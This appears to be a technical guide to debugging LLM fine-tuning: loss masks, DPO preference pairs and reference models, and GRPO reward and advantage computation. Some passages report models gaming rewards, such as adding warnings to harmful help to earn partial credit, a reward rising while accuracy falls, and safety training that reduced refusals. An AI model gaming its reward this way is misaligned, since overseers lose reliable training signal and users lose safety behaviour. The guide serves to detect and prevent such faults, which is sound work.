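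To build the reference labels, a developer can tokenize the conversation once up to the point where the assistant's turn opens and again with the reply included. The extra tokens in the second version are the reply and its ending. In Qwen2.5's template, they also include a line break after the end token, which should stay masked because the model stops before writing it. The script should also confirm that the first version exactly matches the start of the second, because the method fails otherwise. *Agentic RL* ran a similar test on 19 model families by adding a tool's result to a conversation, and only Qwen3 failed.

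The three checks catch different faults:

| Fault | Read a decoded sample | Require a minimum count on every row | Compare every row with the reference |
|---|---|---|---|
| All rows empty | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| 2% of rows empty | Often missed | Yes | Yes |
| End token masked | Only if special tokens are visible | Only if the minimum is exact | Yes |
| Mask off | Yes | No | Yes |
| Mask one position early | Only if special tokens are visible | No | Yes |
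| Wrong chat template | Rarely | No | Yes |

The reference should keep the full conversation so that every truncated row appears as a mismatch. If the script cuts the reference to 1,024 tokens as well, both versions of a truncated row will lack the reply and they will match. The script should also avoid the trainer's template code, since a mistake there would appear on both sides. It should read the tokens that the trainer will load, because a cached dataset may predate the latest fix.

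Some mismatches are deliberate. Hugging Face's *Chat template utilities* describes patched templates that add generation markers and also keep earlier text unchanged as the conversation grows. For Qwen3, the second change alters the tokens. The developer has to decide whether to accept that difference and record the decision. If they accept it, the script should allow only that mismatch.

Tran and Dang recommend comparing the tokens of a few records when a team can't build the full comparison. This check would have exposed their template fault. If a pretrained model has no official template, the developer chooses one, saves it with the model and uses the saved copy as the reference for both training and serving.

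## Checking preference pairs and the reference model

Preference training sends two replies per prompt through the chat template and the loss mask, so an error in the template or mask can damage one or both replies. The labels and DPO's reference model can also be wrong. Lambert says in *Lecture 6* that DPO is now less common at the frontier, but that open models such as Olmo 3 and SmolLM3 used it in 2025.

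### The loss and its gradient

For a prompt $x$ with a chosen reply $y^+$ and a rejected reply $y^-$, the margin $m$ and the loss are

$$m = \beta\left[\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y^+\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^+\mid x)} - \log\frac{\pi_\theta(y^-\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^-\mid x)}\right], \qquad \mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\log\sigma(m)$$

Here $\pi_\theta(y\mid x)$ is the probability that the model in training, with weights $\theta$, gives to the whole reply $y$, and $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)$ is the probability under the reference model. A reply's log-probability is the sum of its tokens' log-probabilities. Each fraction compares the two models on one reply, and its natural logarithm is called the log-ratio. In TRL, $\beta$ is 0.1 by default, according to Hugging Face's *DPO Trainer*. The sigmoid function, $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$, turns the margin into a number between 0 and 1. The trainer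 averages the loss over the pairs in a batch.

At the start of training, the trained model and the reference are the same, so both log-ratios are zero. The margin is therefore also zero, and the loss is $-\ln \sigma(0) = \ln 2$, or about 0.693. The loss starts at this value for any set of pairs, including wrongly labelled ones.

Suppose that after some training the chosen reply has a log-ratio of +2 (about 7 times as probable as before) and the rejected reply has a log-ratio of −3 (about one-twentieth as probable as before). If $\beta$ is 0.1, the margin is 0.1 × (2 + 3) = 0.5, and the loss is 0.474.

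The gradient of the loss for one pair, which Lambert derives step by step, is

$$\nabla_\theta \mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\beta\,\sigma(-m)\,\big[\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y^+\mid x) - \nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y^-\mid x)\big]$$

Here $\nabla_\theta$ is the gradient with respect to all trainable weights. The bracket is the direction in which the chosen reply gains most over the rejected one, and the factor $\sigma(-m)$ scales the pair's effect on the update. *Smaller Models, Better Rejects* (2026) points out that this factor is one half for every pair at the start and shrinks as the margin grows. In the example above, it has fallen to 0.378.

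Other losses start at different values, so the developer has to know which one is running. IPO, a variant that uses a squared error, starts at 25 when $\beta$ is 0.1. The hinge loss in Cerebras' *Source code for modelzoo.common.pytorch.model_utils.DPOLoss* starts at 1. Cho, in *Continued musing on DPO*, analyses a hinge loss without that constant, which starts at exactly zero, so a model that begins as a copy of the reference has almost nothing to learn from. The original DPO loss starts at 0.693, with a gradient half its maximum size, so Cho is mistaken in adding that it would also start close to zero.

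### How two replies become identical

If the two replies are the same sequence of tokens, their log-ratios are equal and the margin is zero whatever the weights are. The two terms in the gradient's bracket are also equal, so they cancel. The loss for that pair stays at 0.693 and the gradient is exactly zero. (Dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network in training, could make the two terms differ slightly, but TRL turns it off for DPO by default.)

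The simplest cause is duplication. A script may copy the same column into both fields, or a model asked for two replies may write the same short refusal twice.

Truncation can also remove the training signal from a preference pair. TRL's default limit of 1,024 tokens covers the prompt and the reply together, so a prompt that long leaves both replies empty. If two long replies differ only near the end, truncation can remove the difference. The sum over no tokens is zero, so a pair with empty replies contributes an ordinary-looking loss of 0.693, whereas an empty batch in supervised fine-tuning gives an undefined loss.

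Sometimes truncation removes only one of the replies. In *keep_end can cause NaNs in output logs*, jdebaer reported this problem in TRL 0.16.0. When the trainer was set to keep the end of each sequence, a short reply in a batch of long ones could lose all its real tokens and leave only padding. The trainer then passed a log-probability of 0 to the loss. jdebaer noticed only because the logged average of the model's raw output scores became NaN. If the lost reply is the chosen one, training on the pair lowers the rejected reply's probability without directly raising the chosen reply's.

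Hugging Face has since deprecated that option. In the discussion under *Remove truncation_mode from DPO* (albertvillanova, 2026), a TRL maintainer compared other libraries, found that Axolotl drops pairs that are too long, and thought this made more sense than truncating them. Dropped pairs also show up in a row count.

Parsing errors are a third cause. Many preference datasets store two full conversations per row, so the software has to work out where the prompt ends. The TRL function described in Hugging Face's *Data Utilities* treats the longest run of opening turns that both conversations share as the prompt, and the remaining turns as the replies. A custom version that returns the shared turns as the replies makes the two replies in every row identical.

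The forum thread *What is the correct way to parse data for DPO?* quotes another method, from Hugging Face's Alignment Handbook, which takes the last message of each conversation as the reply and everything before it in the chosen conversation as the prompt. This works if the conversations differ only in their last message. But suppose one assistant declines to help with spying, the other explains how to do it, the user thanks both, and both answer "You're welcome." The parser would keep two identical replies and lose the contrast between the refusal and the explanation.

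A preference pair also loses some of its training signal when both replies start with the same tokens. Those tokens have the same probabilities in both replies, so their terms cancel in the DPO loss. If the chosen reply is "I can't help you do that" and the rejected one is "I can't help with spying", DPO gives no direct training on "can't", the word that makes the reply a refusal.

If only some pairs are identical, the loss still falls, but not as far. With 40% identical pairs, the average loss cannot go below 0.277, and the batch gradient is 40% weaker. TRL's logged accuracy is the share of pairs in which the chosen reply has the higher log-ratio. It cannot exceed 60% in this case, because TRL counts ties as wrong.

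### A loss stuck at 0.693

The loss stays at 0.693 for the whole run if the chosen and rejected responses are identical in every pair, if the weights are frozen, if the learning rate is close to zero, or if the reference model shares its weights with the model being trained.

Shared weights are the most dangerous of these because the model does change. This can happen if the code gives the trainer the same model twice under two names, when it should have made a copy. Every update then changes both. The log-ratios compare the model with itself, so they stay at zero, as do the logged margin and accuracy. But the trainer normally treats the reference probabilities as constants, so the gradient flows through the trained model alone:

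$$\nabla_\theta \mathcal{L} = -\frac{\beta}{2}\,\big[\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y^+\mid x) - \nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y^-\mid x)\big]$$

With the fault, the factor stays at one half. In a sound run, a pair with log-ratios of +20 and −30 has a margin of 5, and its factor falls to 0.0067, so the same pair pushes the model about 75 times as hard in the faulty run. The model therefore keeps drifting from its starting point with nothing to hold it back, while nothing appears to be happening in the log.

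Suppose the developer saves the raw log-probabilities of a fixed batch of pairs before training and computes them again after 50 steps. Together with the gradient norm and the weights, they separate the four causes:

| Cause | Gradient norm | Weights after 50 steps | Raw log-probabilities on the fixed batch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every pair is identical | Zero or tiny | Unchanged, or slight random shifts | Equal for chosen and rejected |
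| The weights are frozen | Zero or missing | Unchanged | Different for chosen and rejected, and exactly as before |
| The learning rate is near zero | Normal | Almost unchanged | Different for chosen and rejected, and almost as before |
| The reference shares the live weights | Normal | Clearly changed | Different for chosen and rejected, and clearly moved |

The slight shifts in the first row come from rounding, which can leave a tiny gradient where the exact answer is zero. AdamW, the usual optimizer, divides each gradient by its recent size, so it can turn this tiny gradient into real but meaningless updates. A normal gradient norm with unchanged weights can also mean that rounding erases the updates or that the optimizer holds the wrong weights. The logged learning rate helps distinguish these two causes from the case in the third row.

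A loss near 0.693 is normal in the first steps. TRL's default learning rate for DPO is 10⁻⁶, but Hugging Face recommends about 10⁻⁵ for adapters, so the loss may hardly move if someone trains an adapter at the default rate, even though nothing is broken. But a small change is enough to show up in the loss, which falls to 0.644 once the two log-ratios differ by 1.

Randomly assigned labels can also keep the loss near 0.693, at least on held-out pairs. In that case, the gradient norm, the weights and the raw log-probabilities all look healthy. The individual margins move away from zero, but about half move in the wrong direction.

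Hugging Face's *test dpo trainer*, part of TRL's test suite, trains a tiny model with a learning rate of 0.9 and checks that the parameters have changed. This would catch frozen weights but not a live reference, since the weights change in that case too.

### Other faults in the reference

The trained model and the reference can sometimes share weights safely. LoRA freezes the original weights, so the trainer can use the same model with its adapter switched off as the reference, as alvarobartt pointed out on GitHub about a popular fine-tuning notebook. Another user of that notebook reported that passing a separate reference model raised an error. A check should confirm that the adapter is off when the reference runs. An early TRL trainer for reinforcement learning shared layers between the reference and the trained model, according to Hugging Face, which is safe only while those layers stay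 frozen.

TRL can also move the reference on purpose. One option blends the trained model into the reference every 512 steps, with a weight of 0.6 on the trained model. At each blend, the logged margin drops and the loss jumps back towards 0.693. Setting both the interval and the weight to 1 makes the reference follow the trained model at every step, which recreates the live-reference fault.

Restarting a training job can unintentionally change the reference model. If the developer doesn't supply a reference, TRL uses the model as it was when the job started. A new job launched from the latest checkpoint after a crash will then use a partially trained model as its reference. The loss starts at 0.693 again, as it would in a healthy run, so the initial loss doesn't expose the problem.

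A frozen reference can still be the wrong model, such as the pretrained model when the trained copy starts from an SFT checkpoint. Because the reference never changes, many developers compute its log-probabilities once and store them, which Lambert says cuts peak memory by about half. If the template changes afterwards, the stored values no longer match the training inputs. In both cases the first loss differs from 0.693. Checking each pair is better than checking the average, because positive and negative margins can partly cancel. Comparing fingerprints of the reference weights from before training and after 50 steps shows directly whether the reference is being updated.

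### Swapped labels and superficial differences

When every preference label is swapped, the training metrics still look good. The loss starts at 0.693 and falls, while the margin and accuracy rise, because all three measure agreement with the labels. In the surveillance example, the list of spyware becomes the chosen reply and the refusal becomes the rejected one, so the model learns to help with the spying.

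Partial swaps are hard to detect from the loss. If 10% of the labels are swapped and the model can't distinguish them, the average loss is lowest, at 0.325, when the margin is about 2.2 on every pair. A loss that levels off there could also reflect disagreement between raters. TRL has a loss for noisy labels that takes the expected share of swaps as a setting, typically 0.1. The setting must be below 0.5, so it cannot correct a dataset in which the chosen and rejected columns are reversed.

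Correct labels can also train the wrong behavior. If the chosen replies are nearly always longer, or use more bullet points, the model can lower the loss by copying that feature. Truncation can create such a pattern. When the rejected replies are longer and the trainer cuts them off, only the chosen replies contain an end token, so that token distinguishes chosen from rejected.

The developer may also want to change length itself. *ChainPrune* (2026) studies pairs in which the chosen reasoning is shorter than the rejected reasoning. In one example, both solve an equation with the same mathematical steps, but the rejected version adds redundant ones. Reasoning performance declined when models trained on such pairs, both with DPO and with SimPO, a variant without a reference model. The paper attributes this to interference between the updates to two similar replies.

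Preference pairs with very small differences also cause problems. *Enhancing Tool Learning in Large Language Models with Hierarchical Error Checklists* (2025) trained on pairs of tool calls that were often almost identical, with one pair differing in only a single parameter. The paper describes a weakening update signal, and the log-probability of the correct calls fell along with that of the wrong ones.

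### Why the chosen reply can become less likely

An older version of Hugging Face's TRL documentation said that a rising reward margin "indicates that the model is improving". The current version explains that DPO typically widens the margin by making rejected replies less likely rather than by making chosen ones more likely.

The margin depends only on the difference between the log-ratios, so log-ratios of −10 and −15 give the same margin and loss as the +2 and −3 in the earlier example. But at −10, the chosen reply has become about 22,000 times less probable.

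Yuan, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *A Common Pitfall of Margin-based Language Model Alignment*, worked out when a single step pushes both replies the same way. Write $g^+$ and $g^-$ for the gradients of the two log-probabilities. After a small step,

$$\Delta\log\pi_\theta(y^+\mid x) \approx C\left(\|g^+\|^2 - \langle g^+, g^-\rangle\right)$$

$$\Delta\log\pi_\theta(y^-\mid x) \approx C\left(\langle g^+, g^-\rangle - \|g^-\|^2\right)$$

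$C$ is a positive number that depends on the learning rate, $\beta$ and the current margin. $\|g\|^2$ is the squared size of a gradient. The inner product $\langle g^+, g^-\rangle$ measures how far the two gradients point the same way, and it tends to be large when the replies share many tokens. Some made-up values show what can happen, with the changes in units of $C$:

| $\|g^+\|^2$ | $\|g^-\|^2$ | Inner product | Change in chosen | Change in rejected | Change in the gap |
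|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 9 | 2 | +2 | −7 | +9 |
| 4 | 9 | 5 | −1 | −4 | +3 |
| 9 | 4 | 5 | +4 | +1 | +3 |

The gap grows in every row, but only the first row shows what a developer would want. In the second, the chosen reply loses probability, and in the third, the rejected reply gains some, which is bad if that reply contains harmful instructions. Yuan and colleagues saw both patterns on a dataset of summaries, where the log-probabilities of both replies tended to rise for Mistral 7B and fall for Llama-3 8B.

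Long training can make matters worse. *Rethinking DPO* (2025) points out that the loss is lowest when the rejected reply's probability is close to zero, regardless of the chosen reply's probability. In *3D-Properties*, Yan, Miao and colleagues (2025) show that training does less to raise the chosen reply's probability as the rejected reply's probability falls toward zero. They demonstrated this in a toy model with four prompts and ten possible replies, two of which never appeared in the training pairs. The chosen replies became more likely at first, then less likely, and the probability moved to the two unseen replies.

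In real models, too, the lost probability must move to other replies. The survey in *Reinforcement Learning for Scalable and Trustworthy Intelligent Systems* (2026) describes a "squeezing effect", in which most of it goes to the reply that was already most likely. With suitable pairs, DPO does make chosen replies more likely, as the next experiments show. This contradicts an argument, cited in the same survey, that DPO inevitably makes them less likely.

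### How training on refusals reduced refusals

*Unintentional Unalignment* (Razin, Malladi et al., 2024) calls the effect likelihood displacement and defines it as a drop in the average log-probability of the chosen replies over a run in which the loss also falls. The paper calls it benign if the probability moves to replies that are about as good, such as "yes" instead of "Yes", and catastrophic if it moves to much worse ones.

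They first trained models on a single prompt with one-word answers. When they trained OLMo-1B to prefer "No" over "Never", the probability of "No" fell on average from 0.85 to a low of 0.01, and "Yes" was among the words that gained most. They explain this through the vectors the model uses to represent words. The update pushes along the difference between the vectors for "No" and "Never". Because both words are negative answers, subtracting one vector from the other largely cancels that shared meaning, and the remaining direction may favour words with the opposite meaning.

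The refusal experiment used Gemma-2B-IT and Llama-3-8B-Instruct, two chat models that already refused most unsafe requests. Each model wrote two replies to each unsafe prompt in the SORRY-Bench test set, and a judge model labelled each reply as a refusal or not. If only one reply was a refusal, it became the preferred reply. Otherwise, a reward model picked the better one. The team then trained each model with DPO on 85% of its pairs.

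Gemma and Llama were trained only to refuse, with no competing data on helpfulness, but both refused less often afterwards. On the training prompts, Gemma's refusal rate fell from 80.5% to 54.8% and Llama's from 74.4% to 33.4%, with similar drops on the held-out prompts. For more than 70% of the prompts, both replies in the preference pair were refusals, so most of the training pushed the model away from one refusal and towards another very similar one.

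To find the pairs responsible, the team derived a score for the similarity of two replies, called CHES (centered hidden embedding similarity):

$$\text{CHES} = \Big\langle \sum_k h_k^+,\; \sum_k h_k^- \Big\rangle - \Big\| \sum_k h_k^+ \Big\|^2$$

Here $h_k^+$ is the model's internal vector just before it predicts token $k$ of the chosen reply, and $h_k^-$ is the same for the rejected reply. A higher score means more similar replies. Razin and colleagues trained on groups of 512 pairs with different scores from UltraFeedback, a general preference dataset. The chosen replies lost more probability in groups with higher scores and gained some in the lowest-scoring groups. Edit distance, the number of changes needed to turn one reply into the other, did not predict the effect.

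The team then kept only the 5% of refusal pairs with the lowest length-adjusted scores and trained again. This time the refusal rates rose. Keeping up to 15% worked about equally well, but above that the rates fell again. Adding an SFT term, which directly rewards the chosen reply, also prevented the drop but raised the refusal rates less. Human-labelled replies from a diverse set of other models caused no displacement.

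That last result seems to conflict with Yan and colleagues, who found in their toy model that the problems are mildest when the model in training writes both replies. The model in training also wrote the replies in the harmful refusal runs. The results most likely differ because a model that already refuses most requests will usually write two refusals, whereas the toy model's chosen and rejected replies were clearly distinct.

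These models were small by today's standards and were trained only on unsafe prompts. Razin and colleagues note that DPO has often improved general instruction following, so displacement may be mostly benign there. But their setup, which samples two replies from a fairly safe model and trains it to prefer the better one, is ordinary for safety training.

### Later remedies

*Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences* (2026) tracked individual chosen replies through four epochs, or passes over the data. Of the replies that lost probability in the first epoch, 99.63% kept losing it in each of the next three. With the paper's own loss, SquaredPO, which pushes a reply's probability back up more strongly the further it falls, the figure was 4.21%. If the 99.63% figure holds in other setups, a developer can spot displacement after one epoch and stop training.

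*ACPO* (2026), which trains models that read images, instead limits how the loss treats the two replies. In its comparison run with standard DPO, the margin reached about 27, with a chosen reward of +2 and a rejected reward of −25 (a reward here is a log-ratio times beta). The chosen reward had fallen from a higher value, but it was still above zero, so the chosen replies were more likely than at the start. A falling chosen reward is a warning, but the chosen replies are less likely than at the start only if it drops below zero.

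Adding an SFT term is the simplest change to the loss. In *The Alignment Tax Is Graded* (2026), the likelihood of chosen replies hardly fell in runs with such a term, but the paper didn't test the same runs without it. The paper also cites a comparison in which none of 20 DPO variants beat the original after a correction for multiple tests. A variant might still prevent displacement without scoring higher overall, but improving the preference pairs is the safer first step.

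Researchers disagree about what makes a better preference pair. *What Matters in Data for DPO?* (2025) concludes that the quality of the chosen reply matters most, and that a clear contrast helps mainly because the chosen reply is then usually better. Lambert points to later work in which the gap between the chosen and rejected replies mattered more than which models wrote them. Olmo 3 used this idea, with models such as the 32-billion-parameter Qwen3 writing the chosen replies and the 0.6-billion-parameter one writing the rejected replies. On either view, pairs of nearly identical replies are of little use. *A Zeroth-Order Paradigm for LLM Preference Alignment* (2026) keeps such low-margin pairs but handles them with a separate method.

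### Checks before the run

Like the mask checks, these should run on the tokens that the trainer will load, separately for each dataset.

The developer should first compute the share of pairs whose two replies have identical unmasked tokens, which takes one comparison per row. A few matches may be chance duplicates, which the developer can delete. A large share suggests a problem with the parser or the length limit. The same script should also count pairs in which either reply is empty.

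The next check is the edit distance between the two replies, divided by the length of the longer one. Pairs with very low values are worth reading, because some will differ only by a typo or a space, while others may differ in the one word that matters, such as "can" and "can't". Edit distance doesn't predict displacement, so refusal data also needs a count of how many pairs contain two refusals, two compliant replies, or one of each. In the harmful runs described above, this count would have shown the problem before training. The CHES score gives a finer ranking and needs only one pass of the model over the data.

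The share of pairs in which the shorter reply is preferred is more informative than the average length gap. If that share is 95%, the model can learn to favor short replies and ignore the content. Refusal data is prone to this because a refusal may take 20 tokens and a harmful answer 300. Adding pairs in which a long, helpful answer to a harmless question is preferred to a needless refusal weakens the shortcut.

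None of these numbers can reveal swapped labels, so someone has to read a sample of pairs. The reader should see the two replies in random order with the labels hidden, and pick the better one before comparing that choice with the label. Ideally, agreement is near 100%. Agreement near 50% suggests random labels, and agreement near zero means the columns are swapped. Fifty pairs are enough to catch a serious problem. If 10% of the labels are wrong, the chance of missing them all is about 0.5%, but if only 2% are wrong, it is 36%.

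## Checking rewards in reinforcement learning

In reinforcement learning, the model writes its replies during the run, so nobody can read them in advance. The developer can still test the code that scores them. This testing is important because a scoring fault can remove or reverse part of the training while the run looks normal.

### From reward to advantage

GRPO gives each of the $G$ replies in a group this advantage:

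$$\hat A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r)}{\text{std}(r) + \varepsilon}$$

Here $r_i$ is the reward for reply $i$, std is the standard deviation of the group's rewards, and $\varepsilon$ is a small constant, $10^{-4}$ in Lambert's code. Every token in a reply gets the same advantage. On the first update after sampling, the part of the gradient that comes from the reward is

$$\nabla_\theta \mathcal{L} = -\frac{1}{G}\sum_{i=1}^{G} \hat A_i \,\frac{1}{|y_i|}\sum_{t=1}^{|y_i|}\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_{i,t}\mid x, y_{i,<t})$$

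where $|y_i|$ is the number of tokens in reply $i$.

Suppose the model writes eight replies to "How do I bug her phone?", and a grader gives 1 to a refusal and 0 to a reply that helps. If two replies are refusals, the mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.433. Each refusal gets an advantage of +1.73 and each other reply gets −0.58, so the update makes refusals more likely.

If all eight replies earn the same reward, every numerator is zero and so is every term in the gradient. This happens whether the model always refuses or never does. Without $\varepsilon$, the advantage would be zero divided by zero, and Lambert lists the resulting NaN among the common silent bugs. With $\varepsilon$, the group contributes nothing and raises no error. A penalty for drifting from the reference model could still add gradient, but TRL sets its weight to zero by default, according to Hugging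 Face's *GRPO Trainer*.

Subtracting the mean can also hide a broken grader. Suppose the reward is the sum of a helpfulness score and a safety score, and the safety grader times out on every call, so the code records 0 each time. Subtracting the mean cancels any constant score, so the safety score has no effect on the advantage. The model trains normally on helpfulness and the total reward rises, but the run contains no safety training.

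Dividing by the standard deviation causes the opposite problem, because it magnifies tiny differences. If seven replies score 0.500 and one scores 0.501, the higher-scoring reply gets an advantage of about +2.0. Under the 0-or-1 grader, a single refusal among eight replies would get +2.6. A difference of 0.001, which may be noise in a reward model, therefore affects the weights about three-quarters as strongly as a real success. TRL can turn the division off or use the standard deviation of the whole batch. Hugging Face warns that with the division off, the size of the updates depends directly on the scale of the raw rewards.

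### How many groups teach anything

Suppose each reply independently earns a reward of 1 with probability $p$ and 0 otherwise. All $G$ replies succeed with probability $p^G$ and all fail with probability $(1-p)^G$. The share of groups with mixed rewards, which are the only ones that produce a reward gradient, is

$$1 - p^G - (1-p)^G$$

| Success rate $p$ | $G = 2$ | $G = 8$ | $G = 16$ | $G = 64$ |
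|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 or 0.99 | 2.0% | 7.7% | 14.9% | 47.4% |
| 0.1 or 0.9 | 18.0% | 57.0% | 81.5% | 99.9% |
| 0.5 | 50.0% | 99.2% | Almost 100% | Almost 100% |

The formula is symmetric, so a model that already refuses 99% of the time gets as little training as one that refuses 1% of the time. Safety training often falls at one of these extremes, because the model either has the behaviour already or almost never shows it.

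The average reward can't reveal this problem. If half the requests in a prompt set are blatant and the model always refuses them, while the other half are subtle and it never does, the average reward is 0.5. That looks ideal, but every group has equal rewards, so the reward gradient is zero. TRL's logged reward spread would also be misleading, because it covers the whole batch and would be about 0.5, the highest value possible for 0-or-1 rewards. The useful metric is TRL's `frac_reward_zero_std`, the share of samples whose group has no reward spread.

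### Remedies and what they cost

A reward stuck at zero may come from a broken grader, so the developer should rule that out before changing the training. Verma's first checks for this symptom are the variance within groups, the code that extracts the answer from the reply, and the reward for correct formatting. The length limit may also be the cause. TRL stops a reply after 256 tokens by default, so a model that reasons at length may never reach its answer. The log then shows a high share of truncated replies.

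If the grader works, the simplest remedy is to sample more. DAPO, a variant of GRPO, uses dynamic sampling to replace groups whose rewards are all equal until the batch contains only mixed groups. *From GRPO to DAPO and GSPO* recommends this to avoid wasting computation on samples the model can't learn from. But it moves the waste to the generation step. At $p = 0.01$ and $G = 8$, the model has to generate about 13 groups, or 104 replies, for each group it can use. If $p$ is zero, the sampling never ends, so the code needs a limit. Resampling also inflates the logged reward if the trainer records only the groups it keeps. In this example, the logged average is about 0.13, while the model's real success rate is 0.01. Hugging Face's *Paper Index*, a list of the methods that TRL can reproduce, notes that TRL does not support dynamic sampling.

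Larger groups are more likely to be mixed, but they don't produce more mixed groups from the same number of replies. At $p = 0.01$, 64 replies yield an average of 0.47 mixed groups if they form one group and 0.62 if they form eight. According to Hugging Face's index, *It Takes Two* found that groups of two matched groups of sixteen with much less training compute.

Graded rewards give partial credit, so replies that all fail can still get different scores. A grader might give 0.3 to a reply that helps with the spying but warns that it may be illegal. But the model can then keep earning partial credit by adding a warning to its instructions, and never learn to refuse.

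The developer can also move $p$ towards the middle by using easier prompts for a behaviour the model rarely shows and harder prompts for one it has nearly mastered. What the model learns on easier prompts may not carry over to the original prompts, so the test has to keep those. Verma recommends trying supervised fine-tuning first, then giving partial credit if the reward is still stuck at zero.

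### A loss of zero in a healthy run

GRPO can also look dead when it is working. With the averaging in the gradient formula above, where each reply counts equally, the loss on the first update after sampling is

$$\mathcal{L} = -\frac{1}{G}\sum_{i=1}^{G}\frac{1}{|y_i|}\sum_{t=1}^{|y_i|}\rho_{i,t}\,\hat A_i = -\frac{1}{G}\sum_{i=1}^{G}\hat A_i = 0$$

The ratio $\rho_{i,t}$ compares a token's probability under the current weights with its probability under the weights that generated the reply. It equals 1 for every token because the weights have not changed since the reply was written. The advantages in a group add up to zero, so the loss is zero whatever the rewards are. The gradient is not zero, because it multiplies each advantage by a different vector before adding them up.

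By default, TRL makes one pass over each batch of replies. With one update per batch, every update is a first update, so the loss can stay near zero for the whole run. A user reported this in the forum thread *Huggingface trl GRPO loss is always zero*. Another member pointed out that the gradient norm stayed between about 0.06 and 0.12, so the weights were changing. The final loss, about 0.00002, was almost exactly the drift from the reference model multiplied by the drift penalty's coefficient. Rounding probably made the intermediate values appear as 0.0.

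The loss also depends on how the code averages it. TRL's current default averages over tokens, so long replies count for more. If the two refusals in the earlier example have 20 tokens each and the six helpful replies have 300 each, the same group gives a loss of 0.53. Neither value shows whether training works, but the averaging method does affect what the model learns. With equal weight per reply, each token in a short refusal counts about 11 times as much as it does when all tokens count equally.

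Lambert's monitoring guide lists a decreasing policy loss as healthy, which is a poor test for this setup. It also lists a clip fraction of 0% as unhealthy, but 0% is normal with one update per batch. Clipping limits how far a token's ratio can push the update, so it can't activate while all ratios are 1. According to the guide, drift from the reference model should rise gradually. TRL logs that drift only if the drift penalty has a nonzero weight, so a developer using the defaults has to measure it separately.

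The trainer can discard replies after scoring them, so there may be no gradient even when rewards are mixed and well spread. Many setups generate replies with a fast inference engine and compute gradients in a different program. The two programs can assign slightly different probabilities even with identical weights, and the gap grows if the engine is running old weights. *Defeating the trainer-generator precision mismatch in TRL* (Dirhoussi, Gallouédec and colleagues, 2026) describes "phantom" clipping, caused by rounding differences alone, that prevented training from converging.

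TRL corrects for the mismatch by comparing the two programs' probabilities for the whole reply. By default, it drops a reply from the update if the ratio of the trainer's probability to the other program's exceeds 3. A 1,000-token reply exceeds this limit if the trainer's probabilities are on average just 0.11% higher per token. The log should therefore include the share of replies dropped this way, along with the share of groups with equal rewards.

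### Rewards that teach the wrong thing

*Fine-tuning GPT‑2 from human preferences* (OpenAI, 2019) describes a code change that flipped the sign of the reward while OpenAI was training GPT-2 on human ratings. This would normally have produced gibberish, but the bug also flipped the sign of the penalty that kept the model close to natural language. The model therefore learned to write fluent text that would get the lowest possible ratings. OpenAI had told its raters to give very low ratings to sexually explicit text, so the model soon wrote nothing else, even when the prompt was innocent. The researchers were asleep during the run and discovered the problem after training had finished.

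A flipped reward sign in GRPO would be just as hard to detect. It turns every $\hat A_i$ into $-\hat A_i$ but leaves the spread of the rewards, the share of mixed groups and the initial gradient norm unchanged. The reward curve reveals the error only if the code logs the grader's raw score, which would fall during training. If the code logs the score after the flip, the curve rises as the model gets worse.

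The same OpenAI project also shows how a reward can go wrong even when the code works. The summarization models learned to copy whole sentences from the source because the raters preferred such summaries. OpenAI had only asked the raters to ensure accuracy, and copying is an easy way to be accurate. The fault was in the raters' judgement, and because training used their ratings almost as soon as they came in, OpenAI often detected drops in quality too late.

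Verma reports a run in which the reward climbed for 1,302 steps while accuracy fell. When this happens, the first step is to look at each part of the reward separately and read what the model is writing. One remedy in Verma's book is to make the other rewards depend on correctness. In the refusal example, a bonus for politeness would count only if the model also declined the request.

A grader's mistakes do more damage when successes are rare. Suppose training rewards refusals, the model refuses 1% of the time, and the grader mistakes 1% of helpful replies for refusals. About half of the rewards then go to the wrong replies, even though the grader is 99% accurate. Each wrongly rewarded reply is usually the only "success" in its group of eight, so it gets an advantage of +2.6.

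If the answer key for a mathematics or coding problem is wrong and the model always gives the right answer, every reply scores 0 and the prompt has no effect on training. If the model occasionally gives the wrong answer listed in the key, the update pushes it strongly towards that answer. A prompt on which a strong model almost never succeeds is therefore worth checking by hand.

Adding several rewards together can cancel or blur them. Suppose four replies refuse rudely and four help politely, and refusal and politeness earn one point each. All eight replies score 1, so the total doesn't vary within the group even though both graders work. GDPO standardizes each reward within the group before adding them. This makes a reply that satisfies both graders stand out more than one that satisfies a single grader, a difference that summing first can erase. It would not help in the example above,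 because the two standardized rewards still cancel. Verma tried GDPO and considers it a failed idea.

### An error in TRL's penalty

Code outside the grader can also distort training. *Evaluation Blindness* (Bajaj, 2026) describes an error in TRL's penalty for drifting from the reference model. A correction is supposed to multiply each token's penalty by that token's own probability ratio, but when a developer chose to compute ratios for whole replies, the code applied one average ratio to every token. Bajaj writes that the loss and reward curves looked normal, and that a contributor found the error by comparing the code with DeepSeek's published specification.

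For example, if a two-token reply has ratios of 2 and 0.5 and uncorrected penalties of 0.1 and 0.9, the correct total is 0.2 + 0.45 = 0.65. The faulty code would multiply both penalties by the geometric mean of the ratios, which is 1, and give 0.1 + 0.9 = 1.0.

TRL's documentation supports the formula with one ratio per token but differs from Bajaj's account in two ways. The documentation defines the ratio against the older weights that generated the replies, while Bajaj defines it against the reference model. TRL's ratio for a whole reply is a geometric mean, but Bajaj describes an arithmetic mean.

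The larger disagreement is about how many runs the error affected. Bajaj counts every run that used ratios for whole replies, but the error probably affected far fewer, mainly those whose developers had turned the drift penalty on. The penalty's weight is zero by default, and TRL's recipe for GSPO, the best-known method with such ratios, also sets it to zero. At zero weight, there is no penalty for the error to distort. The correction was also off by default in the documentation for version 1.6 and on by default by version 1.10.

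Bajaj concludes that no measurement during training could have exposed the error. A unit test on a two-token reply could have caught it, with the expected answer worked out by hand from the specification. Agreement between two libraries is weaker evidence, since both may contain the same copied mistake.

### When scores rise without a useful reward

*Spurious Rewards* (Shao, Li et al., 2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with GRPO on randomly assigned rewards. The model's score on MATH-500, a set of competition problems, rose by 21.4 percentage points, compared with 29.1 when the rewards were correct. Rewarding wrong answers also raised the score. These spurious rewards did little for most Llama and OLMo models.

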